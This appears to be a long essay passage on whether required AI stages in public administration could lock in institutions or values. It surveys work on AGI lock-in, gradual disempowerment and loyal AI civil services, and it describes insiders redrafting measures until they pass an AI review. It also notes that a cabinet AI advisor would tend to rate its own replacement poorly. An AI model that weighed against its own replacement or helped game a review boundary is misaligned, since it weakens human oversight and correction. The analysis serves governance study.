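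Rights to switch suppliers may also achieve less than their drafters hope. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in a cloud market investigation that ended in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, though some presumably stayed because they were satisfied. The largest providers had already dropped their fees for customers moving all their data out, but technical differences between the services remained.

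Most of these safeguards cost money every year, even if the city never leaves. A large city can probably afford a second supplier, a sample of hand-scored tenders and an annual shutdown, but a town that awards six contracts a year probably can't, and its sample would be too small to reveal much. The town can still get most of the benefit by using the system voluntarily and letting three officials make the award.

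## Could required AI stages fix institutions or values for the very long term?

A city that can't assemble the two-thirds majority needed to change its AI bid scoring might be stuck with it for decades, but probably not for a thousand years, because wars, bankruptcies and changes of mind have ended nearly every institution so far. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI could remove these causes. No one has shown that required AI stages lead to such lasting lock-in, and most of the steps in between have not happened. But a government that ran its whole administration through such stages would depend less on the people who might otherwise stop it.

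### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues assume that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume that AI will be superintelligent or that very stable institutions become possible as soon as AGI arrives.

The argument for lock-in starts with how an institution stores its goals. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. An institution with AGI could store a whole mind, such as an AI system that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma came up, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it.

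Stored data decays, but computers can compare several copies and keep the majority version. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check. With three copies, the majority is wrong in about 3 of every 10,000 checks, and with nine copies, in about one of every 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently. A fire can destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would keep copies on different continents and replace any it lost.

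Getting AI systems to pursue the stored goals is harder, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced system has the goals its designers intended. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting institution would need to solve only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough. An institution that already dominated the world could also ban competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI systems to end up in charge if nobody solves even the easier version.

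An AI system that starts out loyal to an institution may change as it learns. To guard against this, the institution could regularly reset it to an earlier state, have less experienced copies supervise it, or put the same dilemma to many copies with the facts in a different order. If some argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technological progress. Frequent resets might also wrong the AI systems if they have moral status.

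The institution would also have to survive whatever brought down earlier regimes. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years because it lost a war, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Communist regimes changed course when their leaders died, whereas AI systems can be copied indefinitely. Ageing may matter less than people assume, though, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg estimated that the average dictator would rule only four years longer without it. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism, but a new technology would have to give a powerless group an enormous advantage to overthrow a government that controlled nearly everything. Coups usually need soldiers or officials to switch sides, which would not happen if loyal AI systems did their jobs.

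Such an institution could even afford to have an AI system watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that may match a human brain's, and the authors expected the price to keep falling. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough.

All this depends on the institution first gaining uncontested military and economic power. Given that, Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. They think it more likely than not that stability for trillions of years is possible, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

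These are claims about feasibility, and the paper says much less about likelihood. It does point out that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will probably enter one eventually. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 gives a 63% chance over 10,000 years. But the yearly chance need not stay fixed, because people who see the danger can act to reduce it.

No one would have to choose permanence at the start, either. A dominant government might invest only in lasting a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries. This part of the argument is closest to the case of required AI stages, which can also become harder to remove without anyone deciding to make them permanent.

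### Loyal officials and promises nobody can break

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain how automation could entrench a particular government. Even dictators need people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people can abandon them. If AI systems did this work and obeyed the dictator, that check would disappear. The regime could also save a model version it knew to be loyal and regularly replace its AI systems with new copies of that version. This would be a static reference, like the ordinance that names version 3.2, applied to an entire civil service.

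The same technology could make promises binding. Two countries might agree to limit their automated armies and have an AI system enforce the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such a system a "treaty bot". The agreement could last indefinitely, even if both countries came to regret it, because the system's approval would in effect be a required step that they could not remove.

Governments might still want an automated enforcer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A president might make the promise sincerely, but a successor might not share the same aims. A country that gained overwhelming power might also stop caring about the damage to its reputation from breaking its word. An automated enforcer could solve both problems by taking the decision away from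 future leaders, but this would include leaders with a good reason to change the agreement.

### A route that nobody chooses

In the cases so far, somebody has wanted the institution to last. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to lock-in that doesn't require anyone to want this. People influence institutions openly, through votes, strikes and purchases, but also simply because institutions need their work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, so the economy would soon stop working if institutions ignored ordinary people.

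AI could end that dependence through a series of decisions that may each be sensible for the people making them. A firm that lets AI systems make decisions may outcompete one that keeps humans checking them. If the profits go mainly to AI companies, a state that relies on taxes from those companies has less reason to please its citizens. The companies can also spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to transfer more work to AI.

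Maria's benefits agency is a small example of this loss. When thousands of officials decided claims, the agency needed their cooperation to apply a cruel rule, and some of them would have delayed, leaked documents or resigned. An agency that needs only the AI stage can apply the rule the same afternoon. Maria can still vote, but she is no longer protected by the agency's dependence on its officials.

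Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping disempowerment.

Other writers have described parts of the same process. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) focuses on public bodies that treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. Each time these bodies bypass it, people become less able to exercise it, until they can no longer challenge a decision even though they still have formal authority. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have an incentive to undo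 public education and none to support a basic income. He calls this a tail risk and accepts that AI might affect society much as earlier automation did.

These accounts do more to explain how people might lose influence than why the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanence as a separate condition, which is met only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining influence. A population that had lost its economic importance could still elect a government that would break up the companies, unless elections had also stopped working.

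#### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that states could lose their reason to serve citizens. But it sees little argument for the claim that everyone would lose power if AI systems did what their controllers wanted. The heads of leading states and AI companies would presumably notice they were losing control and change the systems. On this view, the danger is that a few people end up with most of the power.

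Leaders can still lose real power while keeping formal control. The British government acts in the King's name, but he decides almost none of what it does. A president might similarly end up signing whatever the state's AI systems draft. But English kings noticed that they were losing power, and Charles I fought a civil war over his. So the reply that leaders would often resist seems right. Resisting would be harder if the AI systems also supplied all their information about events.

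*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different problem. Gradual scenarios assume that AI keeps progressing without interruption while human influence declines. That assumption needs defending, because a society with failing institutions may struggle to keep building chip factories and power stations, unless AI systems already run those too.

The change might also begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI. If the people on those teams mostly pass on the AI's judgements, important work could drift away from human values even with a human's name on it. The study looks at real use, but its link to society-wide disempowerment is an inference.

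### What a new government inherits

A required AI stage could also help a later government that the stage's creators would have feared. Andrew Peterson's *AI Governance under Political Turnover* argues that the rules that make AI usable in public administration can also make it easier to abuse.

Suppose a president wants to use a regulator against political opponents. In an ordinary agency, many officials must agree to interpret the rules selectively, and any of them could refuse or go to the press. If the agency checks its actions with a language model that applies stable criteria, the president's staff can submit a draft, see why it fails and revise it until it passes. Peterson calls the boundary between drafts that pass and drafts that fail the "alignment surface".

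Repeated attempts make success much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each draft has a 2% chance of both passing review and weakening some check on the president, and that half of such measures survive long enough to matter. Each draft then has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten drafts and about 63% with a hundred. Staff might need months to write a hundred drafts by hand but only a day with a language model.

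Peterson's main formula extends this to a whole administration. The chance that an autocratic successor finds such a measure is

P = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + η·x·s)).

Here *x* is how much of the administration uses the AI review, *s* is how standardised its criteria are, and *μ₀* is the vulnerability that would exist without it. *η* measures how easily insiders can exploit the system, and safeguards lower it. If *μ₀* is 0.05 and *η* is 1, the chance is 14% for a small, loosely standardised system (*x* = 0.2, *s* = 0.5) and 54% for a large, highly standardised one (*x* = 0.8, *s* = 0.9).

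Clear rules and good records still make open lawbreaking easier to catch. In the model, that benefit shrinks as records improve, but a predictable boundary keeps helping insiders, so further standardisation can eventually do more harm than good. Peterson's remedies include limiting how many drafts political leaders can submit, separating the people who review measures from those who carry them out, and reversing unlawful measures faster.

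The model also helps explain why the system might survive a return to democratic government. Officials expand the AI review in response to a crisis, and afterwards a well-meaning government repairs the most dangerous parts. The government stops when further repairs no longer seem worthwhile, which may happen before the system is safe again.

All of this is theory, since Peterson has no data on actual governments. He also acknowledges that clear rules could shrink the legal grey area such measures occupy, and that the problem could disappear if this happened fast enough. He expects the effect to be weaker where AI only advises, as the systems in the UAE and Kazakhstan do for now.

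### From an advisory seat to permanence

Several things would have to happen before an advisory system helped to fix institutions for the very long term.

| Step | What it would mean for the city | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice becomes binding | The panel can't sign a contract that the system rejects | Some: a low credit score almost always led German banks to refuse a loan, and WISeR contractors' refusals bind Medicare's claims processors, though a clinician must review them |
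| Human alternatives disappear | Nobody can score bids by hand any more | Weak: Polish doctors may have lost some skill, and some hospitals cope badly without their computers |
| The system influences its own replacement or the rules for amending it | It evaluates rival systems or drafts changes to the ordinance | No known case, although suppliers and staff influence such choices |
| Outside competition ends | No other city, supplier or country can show that something else works better | None |

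The UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor has the clearest opportunity to influence a decision about its own replacement. It assesses every subject that comes before the Cabinet, so it would presumably assess a proposal to replace it. Even without any wish to survive, it will tend to rate its own removal poorly if its criteria give a lot of weight to cost and disruption, as it would any large change. Ministers could ignore that assessment, or easily avoid the problem by having someone else evaluate the proposal.

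Lock-in would also have to spread far more widely to become permanent. A thousand cities could each be locked in to a different scoring system, and the world would still have a thousand alternatives. If all of them relied on the same two or three models, there would be fewer alternatives, but any national government could still do things differently.

The steps don't have to happen in this order, or at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could seize power by taking control of an automated army, even if no AI system had ever advised a cabinet. Keeping AI off boards would not prevent that.

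### Reasons to doubt permanent lock-in

Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, partly because societies might become stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he calls his earlier discussion of this lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". He still finds it plausible but is "far from confident" in his reasoning, and thinks most of his case would hold without lock-in.

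The literature also contains fewer independent arguments than the number of authors suggests. Karnofsky relies for the technical case on informal notes by Jess Riedel, who also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, and MacAskill and Moorhouse call that paper the best extended discussion of the subject. The argument may still be right, but the three publications' agreement on error correction is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

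#### New models every few weeks

The city's AI stage can remain in place through any number of model changes, because each new model can take over the same job. A particular version is unlikely to keep its place when a supplier can replace its current model after seven weeks, and a supplier can lose its position if a competitor moves ahead.

Replacing AI models could either change a city's standards or preserve them. A new version that gives more weight to flood risk changes the standards as soon as the city adopts it. If the city instead accepts only systems that reproduce the old scores, each new model keeps the old standards, perhaps long after anyone remembers where they came from. Rapid turnover also depends on competition between developers, so a dominant world government could stop it.

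#### Rival states

Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other source of change. A government with total control at home may still lose a war or have to copy its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues cite Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while isolated but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Rivalry between countries can quickly lead a government to replace a foreign AI supplier, which it may distrust. It threatens the AI stage itself only if countries without one do better. If AI-run administration is cheaper or faster, rivalry will push every country to adopt it. Competition could also fix values without anyone choosing them. Karnofsky describes a future in which the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings predictably take over most of the galaxy. That would seem to count as lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues'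 definition, because few other outcomes would still be likely.

Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might end. The first country to develop AI that automates research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries. The great powers might agree to divide up space, or distant settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack. Patell and Guest are more doubtful that one country could gain a lasting advantage. It would have to prevent retaliation from causing disastrous losses, and they think this would require several demanding technical conditions. A rival with nuclear submarines at sea could do terrible damage even if its AI were worse.

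#### Institutions that were meant to last

Regimes have often ended far sooner than their founders expected. Finnveden and colleagues answer that AGI could remove the known causes of collapse, but they admit they can't identify and rule out every way AI systems' goals might drift. An institution meant to last a million years would also face problems no previous government has encountered.

Past collapses of governments are better evidence against permanent regimes than against long-lived standards. Germany's civil code took effect in 1900 and still applies, although the empire that adopted it fell in 1918 and the Nazi state fell in 1945. If a government collapsed today, its AI suppliers might lose their contracts and its model versions might disappear, but its successor might keep the scoring criteria because it needed some way to decide cases. But German legislatures have amended the civil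 code many times, which shows that a standard can last for more than a century and still change.

### Commitments worth keeping

Some things may be worth making very hard to change. Karnofsky says that locking in human rights protections could be good, and Finnveden and colleagues also mention basic human rights. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. They suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

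Some constitutions already try to fix values for the very long term. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would affect its principle of human dignity, but judges still have to decide what dignity requires in cases its drafters did not foresee.

A stored mind could fix the interpretation as well, which is much riskier. The US Constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791. American courts allowed executions for crimes committed before the age of eighteen until 2005, when the Supreme Court ruled that the same words forbid them. An AI judge that perfectly preserved the drafters' understanding would presumably still allow such executions.

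A right can also last without a permanent AI system to enforce it. A constitution could guarantee Maria a hearing before a person with the power to pay her, and still let every later government change or abolish the system that scored her claim.
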